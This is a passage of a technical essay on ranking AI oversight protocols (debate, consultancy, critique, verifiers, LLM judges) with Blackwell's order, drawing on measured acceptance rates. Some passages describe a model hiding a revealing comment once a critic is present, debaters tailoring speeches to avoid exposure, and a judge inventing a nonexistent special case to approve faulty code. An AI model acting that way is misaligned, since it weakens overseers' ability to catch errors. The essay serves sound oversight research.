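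Estimating the gap requires only pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The number of pairs needed from each forecaster to get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − *q* grows in proportion to ln(1/*q*)/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. For C's advantage over A at the 75% threshold, the standard error is about 1.14/√*n* with *n* graded answers per protocol. The gap of 0.1125 would be twice its standard error with roughly 400 graded answers from each protocol.

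Feng and colleagues also tested four language models as forecasters of weather and Bitcoin prices. In most comparisons, one model was at least as useful as the other for every decision if we ignore very small gaps, so near-dominance may be common even where exact dominance is rare. They then tried six standard methods of recalibrating the forecasts, and several often made the forecasts less useful for some decision even as they reduced the average calibration error.

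### Can we rank more protocols by asking for less?

Blackwell's order covers every decision, including ones that nobody faces, so one remedy is to leave some decisions out. In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a way to compare experiments for *monotone* decisions, in which the states have a natural order and higher states call for higher actions. A doctor choosing a dose for a disease of unknown severity faces such a decision. Lehmann's method also requires higher signals to become relatively more likely in higher states.

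In the earlier example, the sharp judge failed to dominate the dull one only because the dull one was very slightly better for betting on a tie. If we order the states as "left is correct", "tie" and "right is correct", a bet on a tie is not monotone, so Lehmann's order excludes it and ranks the sharp judge above the dull one.

*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) considers only decisions with two actions. P is at least as good as Q for all of these decisions if, for every way of scoring Q's signals between 0 and 1, some way of scoring P's signals gives the same average score in every state. This condition is easier to meet than garbling, which has to reproduce the whole distribution of Q's signals. Chen's order is also easier to check when there are many states, and it applies to problems of incentives. But it cannot rank the sharp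 judge above the dull one, because a bet for or against a tie has only two actions.

Neither restriction lets us rank A and C. When the only states are "correct" and "wrong", accept-or-reject decisions are both monotone and binary, and they are enough to determine whether one protocol Blackwell-dominates the other. To rank them by leaving out decisions, we would have to rule out particular combinations of stakes and priors, such as all those on one side of the crossover point calculated earlier.

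Another approach still considers every decision, but requires P to provide only at least a fixed share of Q's value, where value means the improvement over deciding with no evidence. Kim and Obara (2026) study when this is guaranteed in *Weighted Garbling*. In one of their examples, Q identifies the true state two times in three. P gives a result only half the time, but that result is right three times in four. P provides at least 75% of Q's value in every decision, and in some decisions it is more valuable than Q. P could be a verifier that can run on only half of the functions.

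With two states and finitely many signals, P guarantees some positive fraction of Q's value exactly when P's range of posteriors contains Q's. The size of the fraction depends on how often each posterior occurs. For example, an experiment that reveals the truth one time in a hundred, and otherwise gives no information, guarantees only one sixtieth of A's value. Neither A's range nor C's contains the other, so neither protocol guarantees any positive fraction of the other's value. Some cautious users benefit only from C, and some users who hardly mind mistakes benefit only from A.

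### Would repeating the protocols settle it?

A user might run each protocol many times on the same answer. Kim and Obara describe two orders for this situation. In the first, which Moscarini and Smith proposed in 2002, P ranks above Q if P is better for each decision after enough repetitions. The number of repetitions may depend on the decision. With two states, what matters is how fast the chance of a mistake shrinks. After *n* repetitions it shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where

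ρ = min over λ between 0 and 1 of Σ *p*(signal | correct)^λ × *p*(signal | wrong)^(1−λ).

A lower ρ is better. It is about 0.783 for A and 0.786 for C, so A is better for every decision with enough repetitions. But these numbers are so close that it could take hundreds of repetitions for the difference to matter much.

The second order, due to Azrieli, requires a single number of repetitions that is enough for every decision. A and C remain incomparable in this order. Each acceptance by C multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 12, compared with only 3 for A. For any number of repetitions, there is a user so cautious that only C could persuade them to accept. Rejections by A are stronger evidence than rejections by C, since each divides the odds by 7, compared with about 2.4 for C. For two states, Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2021) characterised this order using Rényi divergences,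 the same family of distance measures that can fail to settle dominance for a single use.

All of this assumes that the repetitions are independent given the state. In van Rooyen's definition, the probability of a series of signals is the product of their separate probabilities. So once we know a function is wrong, one mistaken acceptance by the judge must not make the next more likely.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose we run A three times and accept a function only if all three verdicts are "accept". If the verdicts are independent, this accepts 72.9% of correct functions and 2.7% of wrong ones, which is better than C on both counts. Now suppose instead that 30% of wrong functions contain a kind of bug that A never detects, and that A accepts only those wrong functions and rejects the same 10% of correct functions on every run. The three runs then always give the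 same verdict, so the rates stay at 90% and 30%.

Repeated runs probably fall somewhere between independent verdicts and identical ones. A model that overlooks the unsorted bookings once may well overlook them again, even if its wording changes from run to run. Fresh randomness can make the verdicts independent given the particular function, but they can still be correlated given only the state, "correct" or "wrong", because some wrong functions are harder to catch than others. Different judges may help if they overlook different bugs, but a developer would have to measure how often their mistakes coincide.

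### Why not just use accuracy or mutual information?

Accuracy and mutual information can rank any two protocols, but they rank A above C even for users who should choose C. With three or more states, a protocol can score higher on both measures and still be useless for the decision the user has to make.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an abstract example that we can retell with functions. Suppose some functions are never used, and the rest are either correct or wrong. Two protocols accept them at these rates:

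| Kind of function | Share of all functions | Protocol 1 accepts | Protocol 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | 37.5% | 67% | 100% |
| Used and correct | 37.5% | 67% | 33% |
| Used and wrong | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Protocol 2 has more mutual information with the kind of function than Protocol 1 does (0.66 bits against 0.31), and it lets the user guess the kind more accurately (62.5% against 50%). But suppose the user earns 1 for accepting a correct function or rejecting a wrong one, and nothing either way for a function that is never used. Following Protocol 1 then earns 0.5 on average, while Protocol 2 allows at most 0.375. The user could earn 0.375 by accepting everything, so Protocol 2 doesn't help with this decision, as its extra information is mostly about functions that are never used.

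Protocol 1 is a scrambled version of Protocol 2. If we replace each function that is not wrong with one drawn at random from the unused and correct functions, and then apply Protocol 2, we get exactly Protocol 1's acceptance rates. This replacement is a form of *coarse-graining* because it discards the distinction between unused and correct functions before the review begins.

Adding noise to a protocol's *input* can help because it changes which states the protocol tells apart. The example therefore doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, under which adding noise to the *output* can never help. If one protocol dominates another, it still does after we scramble the inputs of both in the same way.

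Rauh and colleagues also find it paradoxical that Protocol 1 can be the better choice in this example. If we merge the unused and correct functions into one state, "not wrong", the two protocols have identical tables, and Protocol 1 carries no information beyond that merged state. But the identical tables only show that the protocols are equally good for decisions that treat unused and correct functions alike. The user's payoffs depend on whether a function is used, so this decision cannot be written in terms of the merged states.

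The paper also claims that coarse-graining lowers mutual information for every distribution of states, which is too strong. If every function were used, Protocol 2 would be a garbling of Protocol 1 and would have less mutual information. So even the ranking by mutual information depends on how common each kind of function is.

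## Which rankings follow from how the protocols are built?

Some rankings don't require measured acceptance rates, because one protocol's transcript contains the other's. If a judge sees a function and a critique of it, deleting the critique leaves what the judge would have seen without a critic. This deletion is a garbling, even though it adds no noise. So an ideal Bayesian judge does at least as well with the function and critique as with the function alone, in every decision.

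### Deleting part of a transcript

The same argument covers several pairs of experiments:

| Larger experiment | Smaller experiment | Garbling | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with critique | Answer alone | Delete the critique | The model writes the same answers with or without a critic |
| Whole debate | Opening statements | Delete the later turns | The debaters open in the same way however long the debate is |
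| Transcript | Verdict | Let the judge read it | The judge has no other evidence about this answer |
| Confidence score | Accept or reject | Apply a cutoff | The judge's verdict depends only on the score |

To see why the last column matters, let *x* be the shared part of the transcript and *y* the extra part. Deleting *y* gives each *x* the probability

*p*(*x* | state) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y* | state), summed over *y*.

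The deletion reproduces the smaller protocol only if that protocol gives *x* the same probabilities in every state.

Suppose that, without a critic, a model adds the comment "assumes sorted input" to half of its wrong functions and to none of its correct ones. A judge who rejects functions with this comment accepts every correct function and 50% of the wrong ones. The developer then adds a critic, and the model stops writing the comment because it attracts criticism. If the critic flags 40% of the wrong functions and raises no false alarms, the judge accepts every correct function and 60% of the wrong ones. The protocol without a critic dominates the one with a critic, although the critic gives useful information about each function it reviews.

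The ranking in the third row can fail for a different reason. A judge who both reads the transcript and runs the code has evidence that the transcript lacks. The verdict is then a garbling of the transcript and the test results combined, and it may be more informative than the transcript alone.

Even when one transcript dominates another, the verdict based on it may not dominate the other verdict. Suppose a judge who reads only the code accepts 90% of correct functions and 50% of wrong ones. When the judge also sees critiques, it accepts a function only if the critic raises no objection, and so accepts 70% of correct functions and 20% of wrong ones. The two verdicts are incomparable. If half the functions are wrong, and the user gains 1 from accepting a correct one and loses *k* from accepting a wrong one, the verdict without the critique is better when *k* is between 0.2 and about 0.67.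 This can happen because the judge ignores the code once it has a critique, whereas an ideal reader would use both and never do worse than with the code alone.

### Why debate and consultancy are not nested

Debate dominates consultancy in one special case, though having a second speaker does not guarantee this in general. Suppose each debater makes a single speech, both speak at the same time, and the consultant has to defend a randomly chosen side and takes no questions. Deleting one of the two debate speeches at random then produces a consultancy transcript, provided that the model argues the same way with and without an opponent.

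This stops working once the debaters reply to each other. Deleting one side of a longer debate removes the objections but leaves the other side's answers to them, and a consultant would not produce such a text. Consultancy may also include questions from the judge, which a debate transcript need not contain.

Speakers may also change what they say when they expect a reply. A consultant who expects no reply might defend the faulty booking function by saying that bookings always arrive in order. A careful judge could check this against the user's request and find the mistake. A debater who expects the opponent to quote the request may never mention order. We then cannot recover the consultant's revealing remark from the debate, or the opponent's objection from the consultancy.

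In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which side to argue, and that choice is a signal. Suppose the consultant argues that the function is correct for 90% of correct functions and 10% of wrong ones. A judge who understands none of the arguments can still accept functions at those rates by following the consultant's choice. In a debate, somebody always argues for each side, so the judge has no such choice to follow. But suppose that for 60% of wrong functions, and no correct ones, the debate produces a failing input that the judge can confirm. The judge can then accept all the correct functions and only 40% of the wrong ones. Neither protocol dominates the other, because the debate is better for a user who can't tolerate rejecting a correct function, and the consultancy is better for one who is more worried about accepting wrong ones.

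### Combining the judgements of several models

Zhang and colleagues prove that when several models answer the same question, no way of combining their answers can be more informative than having all of the models' evidence. Let *d*₁, …, *d*_M be the private information of *M* models, such as what each learned from its training data. The paper's first proposition is that any signal computed from (*d*₁, …, *d*_M) is a garbling of that information. This follows directly from the definition, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

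The second proposition applies this to averaging the models' predictions and to debate, which here means that models exchange answers and revise their own, with no separate judge. In the first round, each model draws an answer from its own beliefs. In the next, each model updates on the others' answers, so its new answer depends on everyone's private information. The same is true of every later round, so the final consensus is a garbling of the pooled information. The random draws don't change this, since a garbling may be random.

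Both voting and debate therefore rank below the pool, but the propositions do not rank them against each other. A developer also cannot use the pool itself, because nobody can give one model's training to another as evidence.

A more practical ranking follows from deletion. If each model reports a probability and votes for whatever it thinks most likely, then the list of probabilities dominates the list of votes, which dominates the vote count, which dominates the majority verdict. Suppose three models give probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10% that a function is correct. The majority verdict is "correct", by two votes to one. If the models' evidence is independent and the prior is 50%, the pooled probability is

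0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 20%.

The third model's strong doubt outweighs two weak approvals, but the vote count hides how strong it is.

This multiplication is the basis of Zhang and colleagues' method, which they call MA-PoP. The general formula is

Pr(*y* | *d*₁, …, *d*_M) ∝ Pr(*y*)^(1−M) × Π Pr(*y* | *d*_m).

Each model's posterior already includes the prior, so multiplying *M* of them counts the prior *M* times, and the first factor removes the extra copies. MA-PoP omits this factor because it assumes that every answer is equally likely beforehand. That assumption is reasonable for shuffled multiple-choice options, but it can mislead an overseer. Suppose 90% of functions are correct and two models have no evidence about a particular function, so each assigns a 90% probability that it is correct. The combined probability is 90% with the first factor and 98.8%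 without it.

The formula also requires the models' private information to be independent given the right answer. If five identical models each report 80% on the same evidence, multiplication gives 99.9%, although the other four add no information to the first. Zhang and colleagues recognise that real models violate this assumption because they share training data, and that this leads to overconfidence. They use a single posterior instead of the product when all their agents are copies of one model.

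To estimate the posteriors, they sample five responses from each model. A separate language model measures how well each response supports each answer option, and a small network trained on a few hundred labelled questions turns these measurements into probabilities. They tested the method with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The method was the most accurate on all six, beating the best rival by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. On three of the benchmarks, which have 272 or 300 questions each, the lead is about one question.

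A fairer test of pooling compares the method with a plain vote over the same number of responses (25 per question). The product was 1.7 to 3.0 points more accurate than this vote. But without the trained calibration step, it was less accurate than the vote on five of the six benchmarks. The theory guarantees that true posteriors are at least as informative as votes, but the guarantee doesn't cover poor estimates of those posteriors that a user takes at face value.

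### When does a verifier dominate a verdict?

A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker is the standard example, if "correct" means that the program meets its formal specification. If the specification doesn't cover unsorted bookings, the checker may accept our faulty booking function, so it is not a sound verifier of whether the function does what the user asked.

Suppose a sound verifier accepts a share *t* of correct answers. To imitate a protocol that accepts a share *a* of correct answers and *b* of wrong ones, with *a* at least as large as *b*, we keep the verifier's acceptances with probability *x* and accept its rejections with probability *y*. The verifier rejects every wrong answer, so *y* has to equal *b*. Matching the other rate requires

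*tx* + (1 − *t*)*b* = *a*.

Since *x* can't be more than 1, this is possible exactly when

*a* ≤ *t* + (1 − *t*)*b*.

With *t* = 0.5, the verifier only just dominates protocol B, which accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It would have to accept about 58% of correct answers to dominate C (60% and 5%) and about 86% to dominate A (90% and 30%).

No accept-or-reject protocol that sometimes accepts wrong answers can dominate a sound verifier that accepts any correct ones, because adding random noise to the protocol's verdicts removes every false acceptance only if it rejects everything. With *t* = 0.5, the verifier is therefore incomparable with both A and C. If half the answers are wrong, the verifier is worth 0.25 to the user whatever the loss *k* from a wrong acceptance. It is better than A when *k* is above 1.33 and better than C when *k* is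 above 2.

Some test suites have the opposite property. If every test checks something that any correct function must do, the suite never rejects a correct function, but it may miss bugs. Suppose it accepts a share *f* of wrong functions. The same kind of calculation shows that it dominates a protocol with rates (*a*, *b*) exactly when

*f* ≤ *b*/*a*.

A suite that misses 30% of faulty functions dominates both A, where *b*/*a* is one third, and B. To dominate C, a suite could miss only about 8% of them.

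Models used as verifiers usually make both kinds of mistake. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given a question and its reference answer, each model judged whether another model's solution was correct. A program produced the true labels by comparing the final answers. The best judge, Phi-4, was 89.55% accurate over 64,824 judgements. The top models reached 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

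The program could settle almost every case by comparing two answers, so the transcript was close to perfect as an experiment, and these judges lost information in reading it. More reasoning did not reliably help. Among the 13 judges that worked with both 10-token and 8,192-token limits, 8 did better on mathematics with the short limit, and 8 did better on general tasks with the long one. Majority votes among the best judges added only 0.06 points, as we would expect if those judges tend to make the same mistakes.

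An accuracy of 89.55% does not determine a verifier's place in Blackwell's order. If 20% of the solutions were wrong, a sound verifier that accepts 87% of correct solutions would have about this accuracy, and it would dominate A, B and C. A verifier that accepts every correct solution and 52% of the wrong ones would have about the same accuracy but would dominate only B.

### Scores contain comparisons, but comparisons do not contain scores

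In a pairwise comparison, the unknown state is a pair of qualities, one for each answer. Suppose the judge forms an impression of each answer, reports these impressions as scores, and prefers the answer with the higher score. Anyone who has the scores can work out the preference, so the scores dominate the comparison. The comparison doesn't dominate the scores because, as noted earlier, you can't tell from a preference whether either function works.

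More comparisons don't fix this. Developers usually fit preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers the left answer is

σ(*r*_L − *r*_R), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *r*_L and *r*_R are the rewards of the two answers. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the left answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of −2 and −3. If an answer is acceptable when its reward is above zero, only the answers in the first pair are acceptable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that when comparisons linking a set of answers fit the model exactly, they determine the rewards only up to an added constant.

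If judges compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant. Choosing the best of several answers to a prompt doesn't require knowing that constant, but a programmer deciding whether to merge even the best one needs to know it, as does a developer who wants to find out which prompts the model handles badly.

The missing constant determines where zero lies on the quality scale. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) supplies a reference point by treating a rating as a comparison between the answer and a threshold. The difference between the answer's quality and the threshold then determines how likely a favourable rating is. Unlike comparisons between answers, these ratings can show whether an answer is above the threshold.

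Comparisons of single outcomes also don't show how large a loss is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first always earns 0. The second earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the rest of the time, so its average is −1.1. A judge who compares one outcome of each will prefer the second action 90% of the time, and training on these preferences will favour it. The comparisons would be the same if the loss were 0.01 instead of 20, but then the second action would be better.

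### A close vote may hide a large difference

So far the judge's choices have depended only on the two rewards. In practice some differences are easy to see and others take effort. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models the log odds of preferring one answer as

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in reward that a judge would find after full deliberation, β measures how much attention the judge pays to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for longer answers. A 55% preference has log odds of about 0.2. It could come from a small difference that the judge sees clearly (Δ = 0.2, β = 1), a large one that the judge mostly misses (Δ = 2, β = 0.1), or a habit unrelated to quality (η = 0.2, β = 0).

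Comparison data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whatever rewards and levels of attention we propose, some set of defaults makes them fit the observed preferences exactly. If we rule out defaults, the data can reveal the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the differences between them, because any rewards that agree with the direction of every majority still fit, given suitable levels of attention.

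Inattention also makes the data much less informative. To tell which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 81 independent comparisons if βΔ is 0.2. If attention falls tenfold, so that βΔ is 0.02, the developer needs about a hundred times as many, or at least 8,100. On this account, a critique can help by pointing the judge to the difference that matters, which raises β.

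Like the sharp judge earlier, a perfectly attentive judge does not dominate a noisier one, because more attention is not better for every decision. The perfectly attentive judge always prefers the better answer, whether the difference Δ is large or small. A noisier judge with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time when Δ = 1 and 88% of the time when Δ = 2, so only the noisier judge's choices contain information about the size of the difference.

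Fitting rewards to comparisons can lose information that the comparisons contain. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer the first to the second 52.5% of the time, the first to the third 52.5% of the time, and the second to the third 62% of the time, because only that last difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second answer highest because of its clear win over the third. The fitted rewards are a garbling of the comparison data, and in this case the garbling loses the correct order.

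Preferences like these cannot come from a single reward for each answer, because the log odds do not add up consistently around the triangle. The paper looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average (p = 0.008). Using a single reward per model lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison. The votes also mix many prompts and many people, which can produce the same pattern even when everyone pays full attention.

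### Judges that compare better than they score

The argument that scores dominate comparisons holds only if both come from the same impressions. Language models often give better comparisons than scores, so this condition must sometimes fail.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how well judges choose between several answers to the same prompt. Its main measure, *recovery*, is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. In the main benchmark of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, 67% of pairs were tied, and recovery was 21.0%.

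A second test used 7,000 pairs of answers and asked the same judge either to score each answer or to compare the two directly. Scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and gave a recovery of 21.1%. Direct comparisons tied in 3.9% and gave 61.2%. In pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and was right 78.5% of the time. (The test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raise overall recovery.)

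Blackwell's theorem allows a direct comparison of two answers to reveal something that separate scores don't. A reported score of 85 is a garbled version of what the judge noticed about an answer, and a direct comparison can use details that the score leaves out, even if it loses others. Seeing both answers together may also change what the judge notices, by drawing its attention to a difference it would not have looked for in either answer alone.

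Coarse scores may not be the whole explanation. In a pilot with 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer, which removed most ties for first place but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another test forced the scores onto a 20-step scale and found almost no change, but this is weak evidence because the judge was already using only about 20 values.

Yu found a similar advantage for comparison in a different task. Two Gemini models judged written descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, and a hand-written reward determined the true order. With ties counted as half right, the weaker model was 57.1% accurate when it scored descriptions separately and 65.2% when it compared two directly. The stronger model's figures were 55.3% and 66.0%. About half of the pairs tied when the descriptions were scored separately. The stronger model was worse at scoring because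 it bunched its scores at the extremes, giving 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

Some of the errors in Yu's test come from a reward rule that the judges' instructions did not mention. A craft standing still on both legs gets no landing bonus if its engines are still firing slightly. This lowers the accuracy of both methods, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

The advantage does not always survive a harder choice. Landesberg also ran a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair among four answers, using six calls per prompt instead of four:

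| Test | Judge | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four answers, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four answers, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The last two samples are small, and the large change in GPT-5's recovery from scores shows how much these figures depend on the set of answers. Even so, the results show that comparisons are not always better.

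Scores also contain information that comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot supply. In the main benchmark, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 over all answers, but 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. GPT-5 was better at recognising which prompts had good answers than at picking the best answer to a prompt. For real judges, then, scores and comparisons can be incomparable, because scores help to decide whether any answer is acceptable and comparisons help to choose between answers.

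A developer could collect both ratings and comparisons. Together they are at least as informative as either alone, because the developer can always ignore one of them. But if the budget is fixed, each comparison replaces one or more ratings, so this argument no longer settles which protocol is more informative.

Fageot and colleagues studied this trade-off in simulations with 100 items. When a rating and a comparison used equal amounts of the budget and the aim was to estimate all the items' qualities, a mixture had no advantage, and comparisons alone were slightly better. They then made each comparison use more of the budget than a rating, gave more weight to the best items, and used early ratings to decide which items to compare. With these changes the mixture did best, as the ratings found the promising items and the comparisons put them in order. In one version, a comparison used as much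 of the budget as eight ratings, and the model also used information about which of five groups each item belonged to. The weighted correlation between estimated and true qualities was about 0.6 with either method alone and more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each method at least a tenth of the largest budget worked about equally well.

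## What do measured verdicts show?

Blackwell's order between two verdict experiments depends only on each protocol's true and false acceptance rates. Few published experiments report all four rates, but some report enough to calculate them.

### How to test for dominance

The experimenter needs a set of answers already labelled correct or wrong, and the same judge has to assess the same answers under both protocols. If one protocol gets easier answers, the comparison is worthless. The next step is to calculate the acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong answers. Write *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false one. If both protocols accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, P dominates Q when

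*t*_P / *f*_P ≥ *t*_Q / *f*_Q, and

(1 − *f*_P) / (1 − *t*_P) ≥ (1 − *f*_Q) / (1 − *t*_Q).

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by *t*/*f*, and a rejection divides them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*). So P dominates Q when P's acceptances and rejections are both at least as strong evidence as Q's. In the earlier example, protocols A and C each beat B on both factors, but C has stronger acceptances than A and weaker rejections.

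Incorrect labels can invalidate a comparison of protocols. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and found possible faults in 646 of them. One task requires a series of dates that includes both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepts only nine. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, they had measured a false acceptance rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge read only the answer. They traced the increase to faulty tests and descriptions, because judges were approving code that did what the task required but failed the tests.

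Each error rate is estimated from only the correct answers or only the wrong ones, so sampling error matters more than the total number of answers suggests. Estimating a false acceptance rate of 30% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 wrong answers. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, that requires grading nearly 1,300 in total. Rare mistakes are even harder to measure, because a judge who rejects none of 75 correct answers could still have a true false-rejection rate of about 4%, and the second inequality is very sensitive to that rate.

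One way to handle this is a paired bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the original tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates both protocols' rates each time. Elasky and colleagues use 10,000 such samples to compare single scores, and the same samples could test the two inequalities. We can conclude that one protocol dominates only if both inequalities hold up across the samples, and that the two are incomparable only if each is clearly ahead on one factor. Often the data will support neither conclusion.

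If the judge also gives a confidence score, the experimenter can plot the rates at every possible cutoff, which traces more of the ROC curve. The experimenter also has to repeat the test for each judge and each kind of task, since a protocol that helps on code and hurts on logic may look dominant in pooled results.

### Debate against consultancy on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues provide the best data for such a test. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answer and a weaker model from the same family judged it. The judge could see the whole problem and answer.

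Four of their formats matter here. In the simplest, the judge sees only the answer. In consultancy, the judge also sees two rounds of speeches defending it. In critique, which the paper calls "opening-only debate", the judge sees the answer and a critic's assessment of it. Full debate adds two rounds of speeches from both sides to the critique format. The answering model defends an answer it chose, and the critic may agree with that answer, so neither has to argue for a claim it judges false.

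Their main score is macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 is

2 × correct accepted / (2 × correct accepted + wrong accepted + correct rejected),

and the formula for wrong answers swaps the roles of the two classes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three pairings, though a simpler judge prompt cut one of these gains to 7.3. In the other two pairings the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

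In the three pairings where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections fell by less than 3. These figures are shares of all verdicts. Dividing them by the shares of correct and wrong answers in the debate runs gives the acceptance rates below. As a share of wrong answers, false acceptances fell by 23 to 28 points.

| Answering model / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critique | Debate |
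|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 94 / 65 | 95 / 61 | 95 / 30 | 95 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 84 / 41 | 99 / 49 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 22 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 65 / 40 | 96 / 70 | 99 / 49 | 99 / 47 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 95 / 40 | 93 / 42 | 95 / 46 | 95 / 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 79 / 32 | 84 / 38 | 83 / 32 | 88 / 43 |

(Each cell gives the true and then the false acceptance rate, in per cent. Some runs covered slightly different sets of problems, so the rates are approximate, but they reproduce the published differences between debate and consultancy to within a point. Gemini's answer-alone run included some different answers, and its entry uses the share of correct answers that fits the published macro-F1 gain.)

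On the ROC plane, debate lies well to the left of consultancy in the first three rows and no lower. The two factors from the dominance test make the comparison exact:

| Pairing | Strength of an acceptance: consultancy, debate | Strength of a rejection: consultancy, debate | Point estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 1.6, 2.9 | 8, 15 | Debate dominates |
| Gemini | 2.0, 4.5 | 38, unlimited | Debate dominates |
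| Opus | 1.4, 2.1 | 7, 38 | Debate dominates |
| gpt-oss | 2.2, 2.3 | 9, 12 | Debate dominates |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 2.2, 2.1 | 3.9, 5.0 | Incomparable |

The point estimates favour debate for every decision in four of the five pairings. The gpt-oss difference is small enough to be chance. For the two logic pairings, the improvement in acceptances is about two and a half standard errors, but the improvement in rejections depends on a handful of cases. Gemini's judge rejected one correct answer after consultancy and none after debate, while the Opus judge rejected three after consultancy and one after debate. Only Qwen3.5-122B passes both halves of the test comfortably, by roughly 6 and 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent.

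Even that result depends on the judge and its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answering model's defence and to trace an example before deciding. Removing these and similar instructions raised consultancy's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed debate's. Using the 122B model as the judge raised consultancy to 0.81, and with both changes debate's lead shrank to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant (p = 0.12). The lead shrank because the judge needed less help, while debate's own score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout.

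Rebuttals added almost nothing in the first three pairings. The judge gave the same verdict after the critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the critique cost between a quarter and a half as much to run. Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. The judge accepted 6 percentage points more of the correct answers and 11 points more of the wrong ones, while its macro-F1 and total number of mistakes barely changed. Anyone who loses more from a wrong acceptance than they gain from a correct one would do better to have this judge decide after the critique.

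### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions: the critic must tell correct answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when reading the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says.

Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect, so this advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help. The gap between critic and judge separated those two pairings from the other three. The critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the unaided judge's for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points above it for the weaker Qwen pairing.

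The critic's stance, agree or disagree, is also a verdict, so it has acceptance rates too. Qwen3.5-122B as critic agreed with 95% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones. After reading its critique, the judge accepted 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge in effect repeated the critic's verdict, and a developer could have done slightly better by using that verdict directly. But this would mean trusting the stronger model, which an overseer is trying to avoid. The gpt-oss critic agreed with 96% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones, so its approval was weaker evidence that an answer was correct than the approval of the unaided judge, which accepted 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

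The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts to see whether judges checked the critics' claims. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that Opus reviewed, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the range fell from 61% to 67% without a critic to 25% to 53% with one. No human has confirmed these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is so large that it is hard to attribute to noise.

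Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In the first, the code's check for whether a tree with a given total could exist was too permissive. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, working alone, traced the sample inputs and approved the code. After the critic pointed out the true minimum total, the judge worked through a new input for which the code built a tree with the wrong total. In the second problem, the code printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The critic named that input, but the gpt-oss judge replied with a table showing the program handling zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and approved it with 99% confidence.

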